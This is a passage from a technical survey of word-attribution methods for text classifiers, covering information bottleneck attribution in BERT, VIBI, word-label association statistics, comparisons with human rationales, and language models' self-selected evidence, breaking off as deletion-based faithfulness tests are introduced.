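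They expect the method to transfer easily to ordinary text but leave that for future work. VMASK's mask values are also soft at test time, and those of its frequent words cluster around 0.5. Rounding them would be close to arbitrary, since a word at 0.51 would return to full strength while one at 0.49 would be removed. However, VMASK's classifier was trained with random masks that remove such words about half the time, so it may be less affected by their absence than the frozen DNA classifier was. Testing this would require giving it only the highlighted words and checking whether its predictions stay the same.

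## Measuring word importance with an information bottleneck

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) is a post-hoc method based on the same objective as VMASK. It mixes noise into the numbers inside a trained classifier and measures how much of the original signal must remain for the classifier to give a chosen label. Schulz and colleagues built it for image classifiers, to score regions of an image. In a text classifier, IBA can add the noise after the network has started to combine words, so a word's score can depend on its context, as it can in E-VarM but not in VMASK.

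### How noise limits the information

The method starts with one layer of the network. Let $R$ be the layer's output, a collection of numbers called activations. The layer should come early enough that each activation still belongs to a particular place in the input. The bottleneck then replaces $R$ with a mixture of signal and noise:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with the activation's usual mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$. If $\lambda=1$, the activation passes through unchanged, and if $\lambda=0$, the next layer receives only noise.

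The noise has to match the usual activations because the later layers were trained on activations of that size. The match is imperfect for partial masks. At $\lambda=0.5$, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the usual variance, so the mixture has only half the usual variance, and the later layers receive activations unusually close to average.

The information that gets through is the mutual information between $R$ and $Z$:

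$$I[R,Z]=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}[P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,P(Z)]\big]$$

$P(Z\mid R)$ is easy to write down, since it is a normal distribution around the weakened signal. $P(Z)$ is not, because it would require an integral over everything the layer could output. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple stand-in $Q(Z)$, a normal distribution with mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ that treats all activations as independent. The approach comes from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). It gives

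$$I[R,Z]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}[P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)]\big]}_{\mathcal{L}_I}-\mathrm{KL}[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)]$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}_I$ is never smaller than the true information. It can be much larger, since activations often repeat each other's information and $\mathcal{L}_I$ counts each copy. IBA then looks for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

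$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative log probability that the noisy network gives to the chosen label. A larger $\beta$ leads to more noise.

### What one activation's score depends on

Once the mask is fitted, an activation's score is its own contribution to the divergence for this particular input. Suppose that the activation lies $d$ standard deviations from its mean. Then $Z$ has mean $\mu_R+\lambda d\,\sigma_R$ and standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\sigma_R$, and the standard formula for two normal distributions gives

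$$D=\tfrac12\Big[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2d^2-1-\ln(1-\lambda)^2\Big]$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, an activation one standard deviation from its mean scores $\tfrac12(0.25+0.25-1+1.386)=0.44$ nats, and an activation three standard deviations away scores $\tfrac12(0.25+2.25-1+1.386)=1.44$ nats. The second score is more than three times the first, even though the bottleneck lets through the same share of both activations.

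| Share of signal kept ($\lambda$) | Score at the mean | One standard deviation away | Three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 5.45 |

The score therefore depends on both how much of the activation the mask keeps and how unusual the activation is. This is correct as information theory, because an unusual value is harder to guess and so carries more information about the input. But that information may not help the classifier predict the label.

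The objective partly corrects for this. It penalizes keeping unusual activations more heavily, so a well-fitted mask should let them through only if they help predict the label. The correction disappears when $\beta$ is very small. Schulz and colleagues start every $\lambda$ at about 0.993, and if the values stay there, each activation scores about $4.51+0.49d^2$ nats. The ranking then reflects only how unusual the activations are, and a misspelling or a rare name might rank highest without having influenced the prediction. One could check for this by setting every $\lambda$ to the same value and seeing whether the ranking differs much from the fitted one.

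### Fitting the mask to one input or to many

Schulz and colleagues offer two ways to find $\lambda$. One, the per-sample version, fits a new mask for each input. It makes ten copies of the input, adds different noise to each, and adjusts the mask in ten steps, so one explanation takes 100 noisy runs. Because the noise is random, repeated explanations of the same input can differ slightly.

The readout version trains a second network on the whole training set to predict $\lambda$. The classifier first runs without noise, and the second network takes activations from several of the classifier's layers as input. After training, each new input requires only one run of the classifier. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-sample version, which did better in their image tests and requires no second network.

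The two versions affect the classifier's accuracy very differently. The image classifier ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of test images without a bottleneck. With one, its accuracy depended on $\beta$, given here relative to $k$, the number of activations in the layer:

| $\beta$ | Per-sample | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1/k$ | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| $1/k$ | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| $10/k$ | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| $100/k$ | 42.7% | 30.2% |

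Noise can raise accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4% because the per-sample mask is fitted with the correct label, so it can remove whatever had pushed the classifier towards another answer. For a misclassified image, the resulting map shows what could have supported the right label and does not explain the mistake. To explain a wrong prediction, one should fit the mask to the label that the classifier gave.

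A similar problem remains when the prediction is right. If a classifier gives a mixed review a 60% chance of being positive, a mask fitted to "positive" will tend to replace the complaints with noise, because doing so can raise that probability. The complaints then get low scores, although they are why the probability was only 60%.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, raise a broader objection, which they call hindsight bias. A search over a single input can find words that are sufficient for the prediction, but the classifier had no information in advance that it could ignore the rest. They applied per-sample IBA to a BERT model answering "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" from a passage that gave the practice sites and hotels of two teams. IBA gave the highest scores mostly to the answer, "Stanford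 University", and to words indicating the type of question. Their own method, DiffMask, also kept the other place names and the word "practice", which a model would presumably need to choose between the candidates.

The DiffMask result seems the more believable of the two, but it is a single example with no known correct attribution, and it comes from the designers of a competing method. DiffMask predicts its mask from the layers up to a given depth, so the prediction can't depend on anything the network computes later. Like DiffMask, the readout version of IBA learns from many inputs, but it also receives activations from layers above the bottleneck. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) argue in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* that these later activations expose readout IBA to the same bias.

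### What a score of zero guarantees

Since $\mathcal{L}_I$ can only overstate the information, a score of zero means the bottleneck lets nothing through at that point. If the classifier still gives the label, the information there was not necessary for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues present this guarantee as an advantage over other attribution methods, but they add that the network might still use the information when there is no noise.

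In the earlier review, where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive prediction, the mask that keeps the least information while preserving the prediction may keep "superb" and replace "wonderful" with noise. The zero for "wonderful" is correct, because the prediction stays positive without it. But the unmodified classifier may have used both words, so the zero doesn't show that "wonderful" had no influence. Schulz and colleagues expect the per-sample version to behave the same way on pictures that contain several copies of an object, where it may discard some of the evidence.

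A low score shows that part of an input is unnecessary only if the classifier still predicts the label with the noise in place. When Schulz and colleagues raised $\beta$ to $1000/k$, the bottleneck removed all the information, and the probability of the correct label fell to 0. Every region of the picture then scored about zero, even though the classifier needed the picture as a whole to predict the label.

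In practice, scores are also never exactly zero. The method computes each $\lambda$ with a sigmoid function, which can get close to 0 but never reach it, and a word in a text classifier may have hundreds of activations that each add a small amount to its score. With 768 activations, each at $\lambda=0.1$ and one standard deviation from its mean, a word would score about 12 nats. Whether that is close to zero depends on the other words' scores.

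A high score is only an upper bound on how much information gets through. The true amount could be far smaller, so a high score has no comparable guarantee.

### Putting the bottleneck inside BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) adapted IBA to text in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They inserted the bottleneck after one layer of a 12-layer BERT that they had fine-tuned for each task. Otherwise they followed the per-sample version closely, with the same starting values, ten noisy copies and ten steps.

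BERT divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the usual 12-layer version each token has 768 activations in every layer. Every activation gets its own $\lambda$ and its own divergence $D_{t,i}$. A token's attribution score is the sum:

$$s_t=\sum_{i=1}^{768}D_{t,i}$$

These sums can be far larger than the information in a label. If every $\lambda$ were 0.5, even a token whose activations were all average would score 244 nats, whereas a label with two possible values contains at most 0.69. The score is an upper bound on the information that passes through about the token's activations, and most of that may be unrelated to the label. Schulz and colleagues see the fixed unit as a way to compare different inputs and models, but for text it seems safer to use the scores only to rank words within one text.

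Jiang and colleagues compared layers by deleting the highest-scored words from 1,000 random test reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. The bottleneck worked best after layers 8 and 9, followed by layer 1, though earlier layers generally did better than later ones.

They suggest that tokens are still distinct after layer 1, so the scores there probably reflect the sentiment of individual words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite another study of BERT, which found that stopping the computation there gives results not much worse than running all 12 layers. Much of the information needed for the prediction is apparently present by then. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't quite explain why the scores become less useful after layer 9, when that information is presumably still there. It may have moved to other positions.

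The choice of layer also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues used layer 9 for film reviews, AG News stories and MNLI (a large collection of sentence pairs), but layer 10 for RTE (a smaller one).

The weight on the information loss, $\beta$, matters as much as the choice of layer. Jiang and colleagues set it to $10^{-5}$ for most datasets and $10^{-4}$ for RTE, following a rule of thumb that $\beta$ should be about ten times the ratio of the classification loss to the information loss. At $10^{-6}$ or below, the scores did about as well in the deletion test as the layer's raw activations. This fits the formula for a single activation, in which the score reflects only how unusual the activation is when the mask stays near its starting value. In one example, a $\beta$ of $10^{-7}$ left most of the text highlighted.

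With suitable settings, the highlights can look sensible. In a positive film review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of sentences that BERT had to recognise as contradictory, "never" stood out from about layer 7 onwards. These are selected examples, so they are weak evidence that the method works in general. The method was at least practical to run, taking about 10 hours for 25,000 texts, compared with 13 for LIME and 2 for integrated gradients at the settings that Jiang and colleagues used.

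### When a position no longer stands for its word

A display of IBA scores colours the words of a text, but the scores apply to positions in a layer, and by layer 9 BERT has mixed information between positions nine times. The display might therefore highlight "film" because the position of "film" contains information from "not" and "good".

De Cao and colleagues found a clear case of such a shift in a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. BERT adds a marker at the start of every text and a separator at the end. DiffMask found both markers unnecessary when it masked inputs, but their positions were the most important when it masked activations. Near the top of the network, the model needed almost none of the activations at other positions. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the separator to collect information from the whole sentence. Highlighting a review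 by its activation scores would therefore emphasize two markers that mean nothing to a reader.

The last layer also provides a simple test of IBA. The classifier's final step uses only the activations at the start marker, so no other position in that layer can affect the prediction, and the start marker should always have the highest score. It did in 99% of the validation texts with DiffMask and in 71% with IBA. De Cao and colleagues don't explain IBA's errors. They used their own version of IBA, so incomplete fitting could be responsible. Unusual activations that the mask had not fully suppressed would also produce them.

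The deletion results from Jiang and colleagues are evidence that the problem is limited at layers 8 and 9. They deleted words from the input, not activations from the layer. If the scores no longer corresponded to the words at their positions, deleting those words would not have lowered the probability so much. But this result is an average over 1,000 reviews, so scores could still be misplaced in a particular review. A word that scores highly at both layer 1 and layer 9 is a safer choice for a highlight than one that scores highly only at layer 9. Comparing the layers requires a second fit, and it could wrongly discount words whose importance depends on context, such as "good" after "not".

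### VIBI and newer uses of bottlenecks

VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation) avoids this problem by selecting words directly. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a method for classifiers whose internals are inaccessible. Like L2X, it trains an explainer to select $k$ words, phrases or sentences and an approximator to reproduce the classifier's output from them, but VIBI's training also penalises the information in the selection.

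VIBI penalises the divergence between the selection probabilities and a fixed default. Bang and colleagues argue that this penalty prevents repetition. If a review uses "great" many times, the selection "great, thought-provoking" should be better than "great, great". But the penalty depends on how likely each position is to be selected, not on which words are there, so repeating "great" doesn't directly increase it. If VIBI does avoid repetition, the more likely cause is that a second "great" adds little to the approximator's accuracy.

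The results suggest that the penalty has a small effect. With five words selected, the approximator reproduced a film review classifier's label 65.7% of the time with VIBI and 63.8% with L2X. With three five-word chunks, L2X did better, at 69.4% against 66.0%. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) later tuned VIBI on IMDB and found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 barely changed its own measure of brevity (3.81 and 3.82).

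Soft masks can also mislead. During training, VIBI gives unselected words small values instead of zeros, and with these values in place the approximator agreed with the classifier 74.4% of the time. Agreement fell to 65.7% when only the five selected words remained. Like L2X, VIBI can also encode the label in its choice of words.

Bang and colleagues also showed people the five words and asked them to guess the classifier's label. The participants guessed correctly 44.7% of the time with VIBI and at most 35.6% with the other methods. The possible answers were positive, negative and neutral, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

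IBA seems to be rarely applied to current large language models. One likely reason is the amount of computation it needs. *Noiser* (2025), which scores words by perturbing the input within fixed bounds, explains that when a model generates text, each new token needs its own set of scores for all the tokens before it. At 100 noisy runs per explanation, per-sample IBA would need 20,000 runs to explain a 200-token answer. IBA also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide.

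Recent work has used bottlenecks for other purposes. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses one to detect false statements by models that combine images and text, but does not score words. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains image models with bottlenecks built in. This removes one weakness of IBA, which tests a classifier on noisy activations that were absent from its training, but the explanation is no longer post-hoc.

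## Checking the words against the labels and against human readers

Two of the three questions about a highlighted word can be answered without the classifier, one by counting the word in the labelled texts and the other by asking readers. Counting takes less work, so it makes sense to start there.

### Counting words and labels

Chen and Ji regard "plot" as irrelevant in film reviews. If half the reviews in a dataset are negative and "plot" has no connection with the label, about half of the reviews that contain it should be negative too. The share will rarely be exactly half, so one has to decide how large a difference is too large to be chance.

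Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic for this:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated (1/2 for two equally common labels, 1/3 for three). If "plot" appeared in 600 reviews and 360 of them were negative, $\hat p$ would be 0.6 and $z$ would be 4.9. The chance of a $z$ at least that high for a word unrelated to the label is about one in two million.

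Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of $\hat p$ to the label's overall share. When the labels are balanced, this gives the same ranking as $\hat p$, so a word that occurs once in the dataset gets the highest possible value. Researchers avoided this by ignoring words below some arbitrary frequency. The z-statistic makes such a cutoff less necessary because it accounts for how often each word occurs.

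Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, even within one text. This is harmless for single sentences, but a film review might use "Batman" twenty times, and those uses are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. For long texts, it is safer to count each word at most once per text, as the examples here do.

Monroe and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2008, the smoothed log-odds ratio. If a word $w$ occurs $y^+_w$ times among the $N^+$ words of the positive texts and $y^-_w$ times among the $N^-$ words of the negative ones, then

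$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y^+_w+\alpha_w}{N^++\alpha_0-y^+_w-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{y^-_w+\alpha_w}{N^-+\alpha_0-y^-_w-\alpha_w}$$

The $\alpha_w$ are small invented counts that add up to $\alpha_0 $ over the vocabulary. They pull $\delta_w$ towards zero for rare words and keep it finite when a word never occurs with one label. Dividing $\delta_w$ by its approximate standard error, $\sqrt{1/(y^+_w+\alpha_w)+1/(y^-_w+\alpha_w)}$, gives a score that one can read like a z-statistic. For a word with 10 positive and 2 negative occurrences in two large classes of equal size, $\alpha_w=1$ gives $\delta_w\approx\ln(11/3)=1.30$ and a score of 2.0. The method also accounts for any difference in length between positive and negative reviews.

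### Why rare words mislead

If a word has no connection with the label in a balanced two-label dataset, each text containing it is like a coin toss between positive and negative. For a word that appears in 12 texts, 66 of the $2^{12}=4096$ possible outcomes have exactly 10 positives, 12 have 11 and one has 12, so the chance of at least 10 is 79/4096, or 1.9%. The z-statistic for 10 positives is 2.31, which would give a chance of only 1.0%. This statistic relies on an approximation that requires the word to appear in many texts, as Gardner and colleagues point out, so the exact calculation is better for rare words.

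A chance of 1.9% would be low enough to rule out luck for a single word that someone had chosen before looking at the data. But in a vocabulary of 45,674 such words, none of them connected with the label, about 880 would look this positive by luck, and about as many would look this negative. Someone who wanted to justify a strange highlight could often find a count like this to support it.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of words tested. Gardner and colleagues divide 0.01 by a vocabulary of 28,000, so a word needs a $z$ of about 5. With 45,674 words, the error rate allowed for each word is about 1 in 4.6 million, and a word in fewer than 23 texts can't pass even if all of them have the same label. The rare words of praise that VMASK scored highly, such as "funnest", might well fail for this reason alone. A word that fails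 may still be associated with a label, but the dataset can't settle whether it is.

Very common words have the opposite problem. A word that appears in 10,000 texts passes if 52.5% of them are positive, although its presence barely helps to predict the label. Gardner and colleagues found many slight associations of this kind in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The two words with the highest $z$ for "neutral" were "for" and "to". So a highlight on a function word may reflect a real regularity, but the size of the association matters as well as its significance. The number of significant words also depends on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 24% of the SNLI training data contained far fewer.

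Even slight associations between words and labels seem to affect classifiers. For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them one at a time to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. The average probability it assigned to the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so these figures may not describe how the classifier treats the same words in a sentence. For a classifier trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller than SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points.

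Counting how often a word occurs with each label can't distinguish a good reason for a prediction from a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a true test of language understanding, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic. By this standard, the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is as spurious as the link between "Posting" and atheism. But they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is simply to classify reviews accurately. For that purpose, most people would want to treat the two words differently, and a human reader has to make that distinction.

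### Asking people to mark the evidence

People usually mark a rationale in the text to show which words they think matter, but their instructions vary. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of rationales for sentences from film reviews. In one, about eight online workers per sentence chose a label and then marked their reasons for it. In the other, two native speakers with linguistic training received the correct label and marked whatever supported it. People who already know the label may mark words they would not have relied on to choose it, so the two sets don't measure quite the same thing.

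Annotators also differ in how much they mark. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales, including film reviews that average 774 tokens. The original annotators of the reviews had marked enough to justify the label, but not necessarily all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all of it in 200 reviews. This took about five minutes per review. The original rationales covered 7% to 9% of the text, compared with 19% in a set of 50 exhaustively marked reviews.

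More than half of the acceptable evidence may therefore be missing from the original rationales. A method that highlights some of this missing evidence would get a lower precision score even though its choices are acceptable. Low precision against such rationales is therefore weak evidence that the highlighted words are irrelevant, but a method can still be fairly criticized for missing most of the marked words.

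In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) built a similar benchmark from people's annotations of texts and images. These benchmarks are appealing because people only have to mark the texts once, and anyone can then score new methods against the same marks.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose that a reader marks "clever and moving" in the sentence "A truly clever and moving film", and an attribution method gives these scores:

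| | A | truly | clever | and | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the reader | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attribution score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The reader marked three words, so we select the three with the highest scores: "clever", "film" and "moving". The reader marked two of these. Precision ($P$), the share of selected words that the reader marked, is 2/3. Recall ($R$), the share of marked words that we selected, is also 2/3. Token F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is again 2/3.

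DeYoung and colleagues also compare whole phrases. They divide the number of words that two phrases share by the number that appear in either (intersection over union, or IOU), and count a match if the result is above 0.5. The method selected "clever" and "moving film". The IOU with the reader's phrase is 1/3 for "clever" and 1/4 for "moving film", so neither is a match and the IOU F1 is zero.

Both measures require a cutoff. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids one by using the whole ranking. A common way to compute it, called average precision, takes the mean of the precision at each marked word's position in the ranking. Here the marked words are in positions 1, 3 and 5, where the precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average is 0.76.

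Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two selections agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$. The reader and the method agree on four of the six words, so $p_o=4/6$. Each selects half the words, so $p_e=0.5$ and kappa is $(4/6-0.5)/0.5\approx0.33$.

| Measure | The method | A random choice, on average |
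|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0 |

The same highlights score fairly well on one measure and appear useless on another. The random baseline also varies, so Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa to F1. An average precision of 0.76 would seem much better than it is without a baseline for comparison.

The reader also marked "and" because it was in the middle of a phrase, and presumably not because it is evidence of anything. Attribution methods score words one at a time, so they can easily skip it. Brandl and Eberle examined the most influential words from each source in news articles about forced labour. Stop words (very common words such as "and" and "the") typically made up 34% to 39% of the human selections but only 12% to 25% of the methods' selections. Some of the measured disagreement between people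 and methods is therefore about where a phrase begins and ends.

### How closely the annotators agree

We can hardly expect a method to agree with people more than people agree with each other. For the exhaustively marked film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 and a token F1 of 0.80 between each annotator and the majority vote. But there were only two annotators, so a word presumably had a majority only if both had marked it. Each annotator's marks would then automatically include nearly all the majority's words, which fits the reported recall of 0.99. The precision of 0.69 is probably a better measure of their agreement, and it suggests that about 30% of the words one annotator marked were not marked by the other.

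Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change in short Wikipedia extracts. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or start date given, and one extract mentioned bears but not polar bears. The annotators may have disagreed despite being careful, because it is unclear what would count as evidence.

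Combining several annotators' marks hides some of this disagreement. Brandl and Eberle average the marks and keep words that score at least 0.5. With eight annotators, a word marked by four would be treated the same as a word marked by all eight, while a word marked by three would count as irrelevant. The individual marks are more informative than the combined rationale for judging a single odd highlight.

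### What the comparisons with rationales found

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words for the same film review classifier, a BERT model with an extra network on top. Against the exhaustive rationales, attention weights had an AUPRC of 0.417, simple gradients 0.385 and LIME 0.280, which was barely above the 0.259 for random scores. But deleting the highest-scored words lowered the classifier's confidence most when LIME had scored them, so LIME may have been picking out evidence that readers don't use.

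They also tested a rationale extractor of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced. Without training on human rationales, the extractor had a token F1 of 0.322 and an IOU F1 of only 0.012, which suggests that it selected scattered words, as the method in the six-word example did. Training on human rationales raised the IOU F1 to 0.124 but lowered the token F1 to 0.285. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that people rated a model's explanations more highly when the model had been trained on human rationales. Such training is useful for readers, but it makes agreement with human rationales less informative, because the model was trained to produce them.

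The broadest comparison is by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained three kinds of network on three datasets, and measured agreement as average precision. Their datasets differ greatly in how much people marked:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Average number marked | Share marked | Average precision of a random ranking |
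|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | about 0.28 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% | about 0.07 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% | about 0.56 |

The random figures are calculated for a text of exactly average length. They differ enough between the datasets that a score of 0.5 could be excellent on the film reviews but worse than chance on the tweets.

For BERT, the best agreement came from multiplying each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and combining the products with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Averaging the products instead gave agreement close to that of an untrained network, or worse. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative values would also cancel. Two studies that report "gradient" scores may therefore disagree because they combine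 the products differently.

Agreement with people was higher for BERT than for the LSTM or the CNN, and BERT was also the most accurate. Atanasova and colleagues take this as a sign that better classifiers agree more with people, but the LSTM agreed with people less than the CNN did, even on the sentence pairs, where the LSTM was more accurate (an F1 of 0.79 against 0.77). Atanasova and colleagues also computed every explanation for the correct label, so when a classifier was wrong, the explanation was for an answer it had not given. This probably raises agreement with people, and it makes the figures less relevant to someone who wants to know why a prediction went wrong. The methods that agreed best with people weren't always the most faithful, which fits the earlier distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

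### Word lists as a cheap check

For sentiment, a quicker check than collecting rationales is to count how many of the highlighted words are in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words that people have classified as positive or negative. This takes minutes and covers every text in the dataset. It is a reasonable way to notice when a method mostly highlights words like "the" and "of".

Checking against a lexicon is less useful for judging individual words. A lexicon has the same entry for "good" even after "not", and it has no entry for evidence such as the question mark in film reviews. People can also miss many useful words when they list sentiment words, as the graduate students did for film reviews. A highlighted "terrible" would also pass the check in a review where it describes the reviewer's day.

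Marking sentiment words in the texts themselves avoids some of these problems. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Attending via both Fine-tuning and Compressing*, used tweets in which people had done this. They trained classifiers only on the sentiment of whole tweets, then checked whether the words with the highest attention weights were among the marked ones. Their own method, VAT, trains the attention weights with an information bottleneck. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the single highest-scored word was a marked sentiment word:

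| | Positive tweets | Negative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 14.9% | 20.5% |
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| LSTM with VAT | 65.2% | 60.0% |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| BERT with VAT | 55.2% | 43.8% |

The bottleneck helped in every case. With one word selected, BERT agreed with people less than the LSTM did, although it classified tweets more accurately (77.1% against 71.6%, both with VAT). A more accurate classifier therefore doesn't always agree more with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute BERT's lower agreement to its greater use of context. That seems plausible, since a position in BERT's upper layers no longer represents only its own word. With five words selected, BERT with VAT did slightly better than the LSTM on positive tweets and about equally well on negative ones.

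### Language models that pick out their own evidence

A large language model can classify a text without special training and also list the words that support its answer. Brandl and Eberle tested this with openly available versions of Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral that have 7 to 12 billion parameters. For the film reviews and news articles, they asked for a label first and requested the supporting words only if the label was correct. For the climate claims, they asked for the evidence first and scored only the extracts that the model had judged correctly. The results therefore exclude wrong answers, where a convincing selection of words would be most misleading.

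| Task | Kappa between model and human rationales |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Evidence for or against climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

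The news articles come from a collection about forced labour, and each task was to detect one sign of it. Agreement was higher for tasks where a few obvious words indicate the label, such as "hours" for overtime or "violence" for violence. For abuse of vulnerability, the most frequently selected words were general ones like "workers" and "labour", which appear throughout the collection. Article length, which averages 945 tokens, can't explain the difference between these tasks because they all use the same collection.

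Human annotators agreed with each other on the climate claims with a kappa of 0.36, which makes the models' low figures look less bad. Gemma3's 0.24 is two thirds of that, but the comparison is rough because the models were compared with the annotators' combined marks. The high figures for film reviews may be somewhat inflated, because the training data probably included these sentences, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that it also included some of the rationales. Agreement fell to between 0.31 and 0.33 for some of the models on Danish and Italian translations of the reviews.

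Gradient-based attribution methods gave very different results for the same models. They often gave the highest scores to a marker that opens the prompt, and in the news articles they gave high scores to words such as "Reuters", "CNN" and "By". No reader would mark these as evidence of forced labour. As Brandl and Eberle point out, the marker may still play a role in the model's internal processing, so its score isn't necessarily an error. "Reuters" is more likely to be a shortcut, and counting how often it occurs with each label would help test this.

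Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, combines the two kinds of check by comparing a language model's written explanations with evidence from the labelled data. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same datasets that DeepSeek-R1 was asked to classify. In a linear classifier, a word's contribution to a label is its weight for that label times its TF-IDF value, a measure of how prominent the word is in the text. Unlike a plain count, the weight takes the other words into account, so a word that merely accompanies "superb" should get little credit. For each text, Patil took the five words or two-word phrases that most supported the linear classifier's label and the five that most opposed it, then checked how many appeared in DeepSeek's explanation. With logistic regression as the linear classifier, the averages were:

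| Dataset | DeepSeek's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Opposing words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology (types of entity) | correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Patil concludes that explanations of correct answers track predictive words in the text, while explanations of wrong answers more often mention misleading ones. The first claim seems right, at least for news and entities. Film reviews are longer and offer more words to choose from, and an explanation that replaces "superb" with "excellent" gets no credit. The second result is partly due to the measure, which defines "supporting" and "opposing" relative to the linear classifier's label. If that classifier correctly labels a story "Sci/Tech" and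 DeepSeek wrongly labels it "Business", any business words DeepSeek cites for its answer will tend to count as opposing evidence.

It is also unclear how much DeepSeek needed the supporting words. Its accuracy on AG News stories was 84.8% after they were removed and 85.4% after random words were removed. Removing the supporting words made 276 correct predictions wrong and 230 wrong predictions correct, a difference only slightly larger than chance would often produce. A news story usually contains several words that point to its topic, so a model may use the others when five are removed.

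## Checking the words against the classifier by deleting them

A deletion test can provide some evidence of whether a classifier used the highlighted words. Word counts and human readers cannot show this. The test removes the highest-scored words from a text, runs the classifier again and measures how much the prediction changes. If the attribution method has found the words that the classifier relied on, removing them should change the prediction a lot.

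### What the deletion scores measure

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its own prediction for the full text $x$. Let $x_{-k}$ be the text without its $k$ highest-scored words, and $x_{+k}$ those $k$ words alone. The benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues measures faithfulness with two differences:

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}(k)=f(x)-f(x_{-k})\qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}(k)=f(x)-f(x_{+k})$$

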